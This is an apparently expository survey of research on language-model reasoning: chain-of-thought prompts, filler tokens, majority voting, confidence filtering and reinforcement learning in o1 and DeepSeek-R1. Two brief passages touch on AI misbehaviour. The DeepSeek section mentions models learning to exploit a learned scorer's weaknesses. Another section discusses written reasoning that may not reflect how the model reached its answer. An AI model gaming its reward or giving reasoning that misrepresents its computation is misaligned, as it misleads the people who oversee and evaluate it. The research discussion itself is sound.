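In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct steps are 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid version begins with 42 − 32 = 10, which is how many more chocolates her sister has. It continues with 10 + 35 = 45 and then reaches the correct answer with 45 − 6 = 39, although the 6 doesn't come from the problem or the earlier steps.

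They also tried examples with shuffled steps and examples with steps unrelated to the question. The table shows results for text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, on 800 GSM8K problems. The middle column gives the share of the intermediate results in the reference solutions that also appeared in the model's steps.

| Steps in the examples | Intermediate results found | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
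| None, only answers | – | 15.4% |
| Valid | 43.9% | 48.5% |
| Invalid, but about the question and in order | 39.8% | 39.5% |
| Valid form, but with unrelated numbers | 21.4% | 27.5% |
| Shuffled | 25.2% | 23.1% |
| Unrelated numbers and unrelated words | 9.6% | 11.0% |

Valid examples raised the score from a baseline of 15.4% to 48.5%, and invalid examples raised it to 39.5%. Invalid examples therefore kept over 80% of the score, as Wang and colleagues conclude, but only about 73% of the gain over the baseline (24.1 of 33.1 percentage points).

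The other 9 points are too many to be chance. Of the 196 problems where only one of the two prompts led to a correct answer, it was the valid prompt in 134 and the invalid one in 62. Valid steps therefore help, but less than keeping the steps relevant and in a sensible order.

When the model reached the correct answer after seeing invalid examples, its own steps were almost always sound. This suggests that it had learned to solve such problems in training, and that the examples mainly showed it what kind of text to write. Unrelated examples also showed it a format, but a useless one, and the model then did worse than with no steps at all.

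Results were similar on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each require combining facts. Scores, which measure word overlap with the reference answer, were 20.6 when the examples gave only answers, 45.2 with valid steps, 39.4 with invalid steps and 23.9 with unrelated steps. Invalid examples had also worked nearly as well as valid ones on BIG-Bench Hard, but Schaeffer and colleagues left open whether more errors, or worse ones, would do more damage. The GSM8K results suggest that the type of error matters a great deal.

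These experiments explain how a prompt gets a model to write useful steps, but not why the steps make the answer more accurate. The examples had invalid steps, but the steps the model then wrote were mostly valid.

### Filler tokens

Researchers have tested several times whether extra tokens help regardless of their content. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, had models write unrelated text such as "a b c d e" before solving a mathematics problem. The filler did not help GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. Tamera Lanham had earlier found the same with Claude.

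On certain artificial tasks, however, models trained to use rows of dots as filler have matched models that write a chain of thought. Filler suits these tasks because the model can do many small calculations in parallel and combine the results at the end. This agrees with the theorems, which limit how many calculations can depend on one another in sequence but not how many can run in parallel.

In December 2025, Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that newer models benefit from filler text or repeats of the problem without special training. The test set had 907 mostly easy competition problems, about two thirds of them from a contest for American middle-school students. The prompt included ten example problems with only their answers, and the model had to answer immediately. The prompt also contained either nothing extra, the numbers from 1 to 300,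 or repeats of the problem, so that it appeared five times in total.

| Model | Nothing extra | Counting to 300 | Problem shown five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 18.4% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 44.0% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.1% | 46.9% |
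| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |

Counting to 300 gave Claude Opus 4.5 about 53 more correct answers, far more than chance would explain. Dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well as numbers. This ability existed for some time before anyone noticed it, since the earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, which rose from 19.2% to 21.9% when the problem appeared five times in the prompt.

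In Greenblatt's tests, the filler tokens themselves improved Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy, not the prompt's announcement of extra space for thinking. The model scored 50.4% with the filler but no announcement. When the prompt announced the filler but left it out, the model scored 45.8%, almost the same as its baseline.

Repeating the problem may also help because a model processes each token using only the tokens before it. When it processes the second copy, it can use the whole problem, including the question at the end. But meaningless filler gave the Claude models about the same gain, so this can't be the whole explanation.

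More filler doesn't always help. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.5% with a count to 1,000 and 50.2% with a count to 3,000. On a separate set of generated arithmetic problems, counting to 100 lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53.2% to 31.8%, while repeating the problem raised it to 68.3%. Greenblatt could not rule out that filler helps only with arithmetic, since many of the competition problems also involve it.

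### How much newer models solve without steps

The first column of the table shows that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the competition problems with no written steps, about four times as many as GPT-3.5. One problem it solved, after seeing it five times, was to count the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs (7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105). It failed on another, which was to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11 (there are 8).

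Memorised answers can inflate such scores. On older problems from MATH and two well-known American competitions, Claude Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% right without steps, and did no worse on hard problems than on easy ones. Greenblatt took this as strong evidence that the model had seen the answers in training, and so put together a new set from less familiar sources. On the new set, accuracy fell as the problems got harder, as expected if the model was really solving them. These problems were probably in the training text too, but mostly without the answer next to them.

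Written reasoning still helped far more than filler. When Claude Opus 4.5 could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, it solved 90.6% of the same problems. Filler closed only about an eighth of the gap between 45.2% and that score. The number of tokens can't explain the rest, because accuracy with filler stopped rising long before 3,000 tokens, so most of the benefit on these problems depends on what the model writes.

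### Telling the explanations apart

Two of the experiments show that limited depth and gaps in the training text can each make direct answers fail, at least in small models. Li and colleagues trained their models on an endless supply of the same questions used to test them, so the data had no gaps, yet direct answers about five rearranged objects stayed near chance. In the experiment by Prystawski and colleagues, models could answer directly about pairs that appeared together in their training data, so they had enough layers for the task. They failed only on pairs that did not appear together.

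A word problem probably involves some of each. A model may be able to do every calculation in a GSM8K problem but not have learned to do four of them in a row in one pass. Longer training on more varied text could fix that for short problems, which is consistent with the rise in direct-answer scores from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.5. It would not help with a calculation that needs more sequential steps than the model's layers can perform in one pass.

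Filler text, such as a row of dots, helps distinguish parallel from sequential work. If filler improves accuracy on a task, the model lacked room for calculations that don't depend on one another. When only written steps help, the task depends on the model reading its earlier results. Competition mathematics seems to benefit from both, but much more from written steps.

Greenblatt also reports that repeating a question helps models combine two facts without writing down the first, for example when a question about chemical elements depends on how old the mathematician Euler was when he died. Such models can sometimes work out internally the kind of intermediate step that Prystawski and colleagues had their models write down, so whether a model needs written steps depends on the model as well as the question.

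### When the answer may not depend on the steps

A written solution can look like the cause of an answer that the model would have given anyway. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, that a chain of thought can be fluent and consistent yet "causally disconnected from the final answer". They state this as a general limitation and do not test it. To test it on a particular task, an experimenter has to change what the model writes and see whether the answer changes.

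In the experiments above, the content of the steps usually mattered. Irrelevant variables did not help the models trained on artificial networks, although they took up as much text as the relevant ones. On GSM8K, putting unrelated examples in the prompt cut the share of correct intermediate results in the model's steps from 43.9% to 9.6%, and the share of correct answers fell from 48.5% to 11.0%. That comparison is less direct because the researchers changed the prompt rather than the model's steps, and a confusing prompt might have harmed the steps and the answers separately.

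Written steps matter least on questions that a model can answer without them. The largest PaLM solved 94% of one-step arithmetic problems with or without steps, so it didn't need them for most of those problems. The same is now true of many competition problems. If Claude Opus 4.5 writes a page of reasoning for one of the 45% that it can solve without steps, that page may not describe how it reached the answer. When it can solve a problem only by writing out steps, the text is much more likely to contain results that it used.

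Even then, a complete and correct written solution may leave out part of the model's computation. The gains from filler show that a model can do useful work while processing tokens that don't describe that work, and the same could happen with ordinary sentences.

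## How far majority voting scales, and when it lowers accuracy

With more samples, the accuracy of majority voting approaches a fixed limit, the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right. Since 2024, researchers have measured how soon the gains level off and how often voting lowers accuracy.

### Finding a right answer and choosing it

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled 10,000 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They chose final answers by majority vote, by taking the solution that a verifier scored highest, and by a vote weighted with the verifier's scores. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one correct solution (pass@k) rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The accuracy of the best selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, a gain of about one problem.

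Majority voting won't select the extra correct answers because they are too rare. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts, 10,000 samples will contain about 20 correct answers, and some wrong answer will usually be far more common.

Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions with correct final answers and found sound reasoning in 96, so a better verifier would have had valid solutions to select. On problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were sound. Three of the other four were for a problem whose reference answer is wrong, which was also the only problem for which a larger Llama model never produced the reference answer in 10,000 attempts.

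Pass@k is less reliable for very weak models. Pythia-160M, which has 160 million weights, scored 0.27% on MATH with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, so some of that rise is probably luck. The hand check covered only a much stronger model on GSM8K.

If a program can check each attempt, it mostly solves the problem of choosing the correct one. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Five attempts per bug with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 also fixed more than one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29.6% against 26.7%), at about a fifth of the price. Users get this benefit only if their tests are as good as the benchmark's, and even those gave inconsistent results on 11.3% of the bugs.

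Voting comes closer to pass@k with newer models. In *Funnel of Thoughts*, Park, Han and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 solutions per problem from six reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. On two years of AIME, a hard American school math competition, average accuracy was 60.7% for one solution and 75.0% for a vote, while pass@32 was 83.1%, so voting achieved almost two thirds of the possible gain over a single solution.

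### Spending the same computation on something else

The same amount of computation can be spent on sampling more solutions from a small model or fewer from a larger one. Wu and colleagues compared two sizes of Llemma, a model specialised in mathematics. At equal computation, the 7-billion-weight version did better than the 34-billion-weight version until it had sampled 128 solutions. After that, its accuracy had levelled off and the larger model was the better choice.

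A verifier can raise the accuracy at which voting levels off. If each vote is weighted by the verifier's score, the answer with the largest product of probability and average score wins after many samples. Suppose the model reaches the right answer 40% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time, so a plain vote fails. If the verifier's scores average 0.6 for solutions with the right answer and 0.4 for those with the wrong one, the products are 0.24 and 0.20, and the right answer wins. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, weighted voting consistently beat plain voting.

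They also used a verifier to guide the model as it wrote. Their method, REBASE, scores partial solutions after each step and generates more continuations of the promising ones. The smaller Llemma model with REBASE beat the larger one with plain voting at every compute budget they tested. Monte Carlo tree search, a better-known search method, did poorly because it left many solutions unfinished, with no answer to count in the vote.

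Searching harder can also make results worse. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 MATH problems, sorted into five levels by how often the model solved them. They compared beam search with choosing among complete solutions. Their beam search keeps the partial solutions that a verifier scores highest and samples several next steps for each.

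Beam search was more accurate than choosing among complete solutions when there were few samples, but often less accurate when there were many. On the two easiest difficulty levels, its accuracy fell as the budget grew because it found solutions that the verifier scored too highly, including some that ended in repetitive steps and others only a step or two long. On the next two levels beam search was consistently better, and on the hardest level no method made much progress.

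Snell and colleagues found that choosing the method by question difficulty gave roughly the same accuracy as a fixed method with up to four times as many samples. The reduction in samples is smaller in practice, because they used 2,048 samples per question to estimate difficulty and did not count them.

Snell and colleagues also had a fine-tuned model revise its own answers, which worked slightly better than sampling answers independently. However, the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision, so choosing among the revisions still required a vote or a verifier.

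One study also compared extra sampling from a smaller model with using a model about 14 times as large. For the same total computation, the smaller model often did better on easier questions, but the larger model did better on the hardest ones. The better choice also depends on how many questions the model will answer, since extra training is done once but extra samples are needed for every question.

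### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

When a test mixes easy and hard questions, the best number of votes can be small. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) analysed questions with two possible answers. Suppose a single sample has an 85% chance of being right on each of 60% of the questions, and a 40% chance on each of the rest.

| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
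|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 71.1% |
| 11 | 99.7% | 24.7% | 69.7% |
| 21 | almost 100% | 17.4% | 67.0% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

Five votes are best here, and 21 votes are no better than one. Two extra votes can change the outcome only if the earlier votes were split as evenly as possible. For an odd number of votes K and a success rate p, adding two votes changes the accuracy by

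(2p − 1) × C(K, (K+1)/2) × [p(1 − p)]^((K+1)/2)

The value of p(1 − p) is about 0.13 on the easy questions and 0.24 on the hard ones. As the number of votes grows, close votes therefore become rare much sooner on the easy questions, and accuracy on the hard questions keeps falling after accuracy on the easy ones has almost stopped rising.

If α is the share of easy questions, and p₁ and p₂ are the success rates on easy and hard ones, the best number of votes is roughly

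K* = 2 × log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

This gives 5.2 for the example. With these success rates, accuracy rises at first only if easy questions make up more than about 35% of the test. The printed theorem reverses this condition by mistake. Under that version, accuracy in the example would keep rising forever, but it must end at 60%.

Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern with GPT-3.5 on real questions. In one experiment, the model judged 500 factual claims by choosing among four verdicts, and accuracy rose and then fell as the number of votes went from 2 to 1,000. A single answer was right 67% of the time on one easy claim, but on a hard one it was right 34% of the time and gave the same wrong verdict 56% of the time.

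### Harm on most GPQA Diamond questions

An average can hide many such losses. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) sampled 64 answers to each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics. The two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, are small and were not trained as reasoning models.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
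| Questions on which voting lowered the chance of a right answer | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, 64 votes | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question (points) | 47 | 46 |
| Largest gain on one question (points) | 66 | 70 |

Bahuguna set a threshold of 33% for the share of harmed questions before analysing a subset of 151 questions, and both models far exceeded it. The effect is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the analysis.

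These percentages overstate the harm, because a question counts as harmed if the chance of a right answer falls at all. A fall from 5% to zero counts as much as one from 45% to zero. Such small losses are common when a model is weak in a subject, and Llama-3-8B scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Voting still gave slightly more right answers overall than a single sample.

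### Why agreement didn't identify the harmful votes

A user who already knew the correct answers could vote only on the questions where voting helps. Choosing the best number of votes for each question in this way would have raised accuracy to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama, although Bahuguna estimates that several percentage points of the increase come from using the same samples to choose the number of votes and to measure accuracy.

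Agreement among the samples was a poor guide to accuracy. Where Qwen's samples agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, lower than where its samples agreed least. Wang and colleagues had found in 2022 that agreement among PaLM's samples did track accuracy on GSM8K, so whether agreement predicts accuracy depends on the model and the test. Bahuguna has withdrawn an earlier explanation of the failure and now leaves the cause open.

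Bahuguna also tried a rule that drew eight samples, accepted their most common answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise took a majority vote over 64. It scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost the same as always voting. The rule had little chance to do better, because when eight samples largely agree, a vote over 64 will usually choose the same answer. It also never returns a single random sample, which would help on the questions where voting lowers accuracy. The accuracy figures at high agreement are stronger evidence against using agreement as a signal.

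The model's own probabilities were no more useful for choosing among answers to one question. When a Qwen sample disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically gave the letter it chose over 700 million times the probability of the next most likely letter. The model has already written reasoning that leads to that letter before choosing it, so its near-certainty about the letter is little evidence that the reasoning is right.

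### Five votes in even smaller models

In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found less harm, but they measured something different. They compared a vote over five samples with the greedy answer, using models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights. They ran each model at normal and reduced numerical precision on 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH.

Across the eight comparisons, voting turned a right answer into a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of the problems and a wrong answer into a right one on 4% to 12.5%. Accuracy rose by 1.5 to 7 percentage points in seven comparisons and fell by 3 in the other. In that one, voting made 14 right answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right, a difference that could easily be chance.

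These rates count changed answers, whereas Bahuguna counted questions on which the chance of a right answer fell by any amount. The 10.5% and 56.6% figures therefore measure different things. In both studies, voting usually raised average accuracy but made some individual answers worse.

In 80% to 90% of the cases where voting did harm, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. Yang and colleagues doubt that taking more samples is the obvious fix, because the right answer was often already among the five but lost. However, they didn't test votes with more than five samples, and such a small lead is often due to chance, which more samples could correct.

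Yang and colleagues also used the model's confidence in its greedy answer, and some simple features of the question, to decide when to skip the vote. This cut computation by 36% to 79% and kept about 98% of the accuracy, but the lower end of the uncertainty range for the 98% figure was between 76% and 86%.

### Stopping early saves computation

In many votes, the winning answer is clear long before the last solution is sampled. A method called Adaptive Consistency samples solutions one at a time and stops when another answer is unlikely to overtake the leading one. In tests by Park and colleagues, it scored 75.2% on AIME, compared with 75.0% for the full vote over 32 solutions, and used 45% less computation for attention, the part of a forward pass in which each token draws on earlier ones. On easier problems it used 66% less, since the solutions agreed sooner.

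The paper's own method starts all 32 solutions at once and abandons some of them partway. Wrong solutions averaged 16,128 tokens and right ones 5,575, and the wrong ones contained more hesitation words such as "Wait" and "perhaps". At fixed points, the program saves the finished answers and drops the unfinished solutions with the most hesitation words. In 3,580 of 3,600 cases, this method and the full vote were either both right or both wrong. Attention computation fell by about half and total computation by 29%.

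Both methods are meant to reproduce the result of the full vote with less computation. They also repeat its mistakes, because samples agree quickly when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

### Filtering votes by confidence

Wang and colleagues had found in 2022 that weighting votes by probability did not help. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, tried again with reasoning models, whose solutions are long enough for confidence to vary along the way. Their method, DeepConf, calculates the model's confidence at each token from the k most probable candidates:

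C = −(1/k) Σⱼ log P(j)

The confidence score C is high when the model puts almost all its probability on one token, because the other candidates then have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms. One version of the method averages C over the last 2,048 tokens of each solution, keeps the tenth of solutions with the highest averages, and takes a weighted vote among them.

The table gives some results with 512 solutions per problem. HMMT is another school competition. The weighted vote without filtering uses the average confidence over the whole solution.

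| Model and test | One solution | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Weighted vote, top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA Diamond | 62.8% | 72.5% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
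| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Weighting alone made almost no difference, which agrees with Althoubi's later result. Filtering helped in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and test, but it mostly benefited DeepSeek-8B, which gained 5.5 points on average, while the other two models gained about half a point. GPT-OSS-120B lost 4 points on HMMT because it assigned high confidence to wrong answers.

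The best-known figure, 99.9% on AIME 2025, is also less impressive than it looks. The test has only 30 problems, so the gain over a plain vote is less than one problem. The other filtered versions scored between 96.9% and 98.1%.

DeepConf's token savings are more dependable. It can also abandon a solution as soon as confidence drops too low, and stop sampling once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. In its stricter setting, this cut the number of tokens by 44% to 85% on the mathematics tests, and accuracy never fell by more than about a percentage point. A plain vote over 512 solutions takes enough computation to make this worthwhile, since DeepSeek-8B wrote about 26,000 tokens per solution on AIME 2025.

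Later tests found small gains in accuracy. In *Adapter Thickets* (2026), filtering by confidence scored about half a point higher than plain voting for a base model without extra training, but no higher for a model with full reinforcement learning. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports 43.8% with DeepConf and 43.2% with plain voting on a set of website tasks. Filtering by confidence also needs the probabilities of individual tokens, which some commercial services do not provide.

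### Tuning on problems with known answers

Agreement and confidence both come from the model, so neither can reliably expose an error that the model makes consistently. Li and Long (2026) found in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* that a wrong answer outvoted the right one on more than a quarter of 500 MATH problems for both GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B. A developer can detect this by testing on problems with known answers, then choose the number of votes that works best.

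Choosing the best of many settings makes the winner look better than it is, because some of its lead is luck. Li and Long tried 25 settings of GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K and calculated the usual 95% upper limit on the winner's error rate. The winner's error rate on new problems exceeded that limit in 22.5% of trials.

They derive a limit that allows for the search. Before testing, the developer gives each setting a weight P, and the weights add up to 1. With n labelled problems, a measured error rate L̂ and a true error rate L, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ, whichever setting the developer picks:

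kl(L̂, L) ≤ [log(1/P) + log(2√n × n(n + 1)/δ)] / n

where kl(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far apart two error rates are. Trying more settings means giving each a smaller weight, which loosens the limit. The developer may also stop collecting labels at any time.

The guaranteed limit on the error rate can be well above the actual rate. With 659 labelled problems and a choice among 1, 3, 5 and 9 votes, the limit was 10.9%, while the error rate on other problems was 3.9%. The guarantee also requires new questions to resemble the labelled ones, and it covers only the average error rate, so a user can't use it to identify which particular vote is wrong.

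### Answers that can't be matched

Voting works only if a program can tell when two answers are the same. Two correct proofs or two good essays rarely match word for word, so counting identical outputs would be useless. A proof checker can replace the vote for proofs in a formal language such as Lean. Brown and colleagues point out that choosing among samples of creative writing takes a more subjective comparison.

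Developers have also used different methods for different kinds of output. Chen and colleagues report that Google's Gemini Ultra got its record score on MMLU by voting over 32 responses, while AlphaCode 2, Google's system for programming contests, generated up to a million programs per problem and filtered them. These methods were used for a benchmark and a contest, so we can't infer from them how a product that runs several solutions in parallel chooses what to show its users.

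A model can also read all the attempts and write a new solution, which could use a correct step from an attempt that ended in a wrong answer. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, tested this on problems where at most three of eight attempts were right. On the AIME 2025 problems where all eight were wrong, voting necessarily scored zero, but Qwen3-4B solved 32.9% when it was given the attempts in its prompt and allowed to reason.

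But the same model solved 71.7% of the problems without seeing the attempts, so the wrong attempts seem to have misled it. Briefly training the model on the attempts before it answered raised the score to 69.5%, still slightly below 71.7%. When some of the attempts were right, this training beat working without them by about 10 points on average over ten tests. But the training changes the model's weights for each problem, so the gain doesn't come from inference alone.

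## From 2024: reasoning built in by training, and what prompting still adds

Chain-of-thought prompting got already trained models to write out steps they would otherwise skip. From 2024, developers trained models to write such steps by default, so asking for them now often changes little. Many published comparisons confuse the effect of asking for steps with the effect of the steps themselves.

### Training on solutions that reach the right answer

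Two months after chain-of-thought prompting appeared, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) described a way to train a model on its own reasoning steps. Their method, *STaR*, is a loop that turns about ten worked examples into a large training set. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. Chain-of-thought prompting had made other models of that size less accurate.

1. Put the worked examples in a prompt and have the model write steps and an answer for each training question.
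2. Keep every solution whose final answer matches the answer key.
3. For each question the model got wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and have the model write steps that lead to it. Keep the solutions that succeed, but delete the hint.
4. Fine-tune the original model on all the solutions kept.
5. Start again with the fine-tuned model, and stop when accuracy no longer rises.

Without the hints, the model would train only on questions it could already solve, and it would stop improving once a round added no newly solved questions.

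On CommonsenseQA, the model scored 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone and 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times as large. On addition of numbers with up to five digits, the model reached 89.5% after 16 rounds of the loop, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers alone. With prompting alone, GPT-J had solved fewer than 1% of addition problems with two-digit numbers, so training produced nearly all of this ability.

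The filter in step 2 checks only the final answer. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a random guess passes a fifth of the time, and the steps before it pass too, even if they are wrong. The verifier's training labels in the GSM8K paper had the same weakness.

Zelikman and colleagues point out that their loop approximates reinforcement learning, in which training makes outputs with higher rewards more probable. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the wrong solutions drop out of the calculation, as they do in step 2.

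### OpenAI's o1

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how large-scale reinforcement learning trained o1 to write a long chain of thought before its answer. Nye and colleagues had suggested something similar for scratchpads in 2021. The announcement does not explain what the training rewarded, and users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning.

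OpenAI published two charts in which o1's accuracy on AIME rose smoothly with computation, one for the computation used in reinforcement learning and one for the computation the finished model used for each answer. Both charts plot computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation rather than adding a fixed amount.

On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74.4% of the problems with one sample and 83.3% with a majority vote over 64. It reached 93% when a learned scoring function, a kind of verifier, chose among 1,000 samples. Voting helped less on GPQA Diamond, where it raised o1's accuracy from 77.3% to 78.0%. On the biology questions in that test, accuracy fell from 69.2% to 68.4%.

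OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, an earlier model that scored 9.3% on the same AIME problems (the text of the announcement gives 12%). OpenAI did not publish the starting model's score, so this comparison doesn't measure o1 before and after training.

### DeepSeek-R1 and a reward that a program can check

The Chinese company DeepSeek did publish a before-and-after comparison. *DeepSeek-R1*, released in January 2025 and published in a version in the journal Nature that September, describes two models. DeepSeek trained the simpler one, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to a model that had only been pre-trained, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions.

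The model was given a fixed prompt to write its reasoning first and then its answer, each between markers. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to proper use of the markers, and a program checked both. For mathematics, the program compared the final answer with the answer key, and for programming problems, it ran the code on test cases. The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning steps were sound.

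DeepSeek chose simple rules over a trained scorer because it had seen models learn to exploit a scorer's weaknesses during long training. But rules work only where a program can recognise a right answer, and DeepSeek names writing as a task where a reliable reward is hard to build.

For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions, and the training procedure compared their rewards. The advantage of solution i is

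Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

where rᵢ is its reward. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable, with limits on how far the model can change at each step.

Suppose all 16 solutions use the markers properly and 4 of them are correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct solution then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they score the same and the model has nothing to learn from them. The method therefore needs a starting model that already solves some of the problems some of the time.

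The table gives results on the 2024 AIME. A vote used 64 samples for OpenAI's models and 16 for DeepSeek's.

| Model | One sample | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview, an early version of o1 | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero before reinforcement learning | 15.6% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero after it | 77.9% | 86.7% |

Reinforcement learning added 62 points to DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score, and majority voting added another 9. The prompt asked for reasoning both before and after training, so the 62 points measure how much the model's reasoning improved, not the benefit of writing out steps.

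The solutions also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Length itself earned no reward, so longer solutions presumably became common because they were right more often. DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point. The model had also begun to check its work and try other approaches. At one stage in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in its solutions.

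The starting model may already have had some exposure to this kind of reasoning. DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in its pre-training text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it did not add them on purpose. Reinforcement learning may have worked partly by making the model more often use reasoning it had already picked up from such text.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The company trained its second model, DeepSeek-R1, by alternating fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning data included solutions sampled from the model and filtered, much as in STaR. An early version, fine-tuned on a few thousand readable examples, scored 59.0% on AIME. A round of reinforcement learning raised this to 74.0%, and the finished model scored 79.8%.

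DeepSeek-R1 writes more on hard problems than on easy ones, whereas a fixed majority vote uses the same number of samples for every problem. R1 still sometimes writes far too much on easy problems.

### A vote in place of the answer key

DeepSeek's reward requires problems with known answers. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, replaces the known answers with a majority vote. The model samples many answers to a question, the program treats the most common one as correct, and every sample that agrees with it earns a reward. The model trains on a benchmark's questions without the answer key and is then tested on the same benchmark. Despite its name, the method changes the model's weights, so it is not an inference-time method.

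The reward is wrong whenever the vote is wrong. In the earlier example, a model gets a question right 40% of the time, gives one wrong answer 50% of the time and gives another 10% of the time. A typical batch of ten samples contains five copies of the common wrong answer, which becomes the label. Those five samples have an advantage of 1 and the other five, including the four correct ones, have −1, so training makes the correct answer less common.

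Plain voting would also have failed on this question, but a single sample would still have been right 40% of the time. Enough training on the vote's winning answer reduces that 40% to zero.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward and wins a larger share of the vote each round. It proposes checking answers with an outside tool before rewarding them. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds a majority, though strictly it only has to be the most common answer. Its method tracks the winning answer's share of the vote and how often the winning answer changes during training. Neither measure needs an answer key, but a large and stable majority for a wrong answer would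 look the same as one for the right answer.

The label also fails to reflect how close the vote was. An answer that wins by 21 votes to 20 counts as correct just as much as one that wins by 60 to 4. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the vote for discarding this information, including correct answers that came second. *SelectTTRL* (2026) leaves the reward unchanged and instead selects which questions to train on.

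### Which tasks and models benefit from a request for steps

By 2024 researchers had begun to ask whether chain-of-thought prompting was still worth the extra time and computing. Sprague and colleagues (2024) concluded in *To CoT or not to CoT?* that it helps mainly on mathematics and symbolic reasoning. This fits the early results, in which PaLM gained 39 points on GSM8K and less than 2 on CommonsenseQA.

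Ariel and colleagues retested this pattern on BIG-Bench Hard and found that it held. The gain from writing out steps was 14.5 points larger on tasks that follow a definite procedure than on tasks about language, and 18.2 points larger under a stricter comparison. On HotpotQA, where the model combines facts from several Wikipedia passages, the median gain was only 0.7 points.

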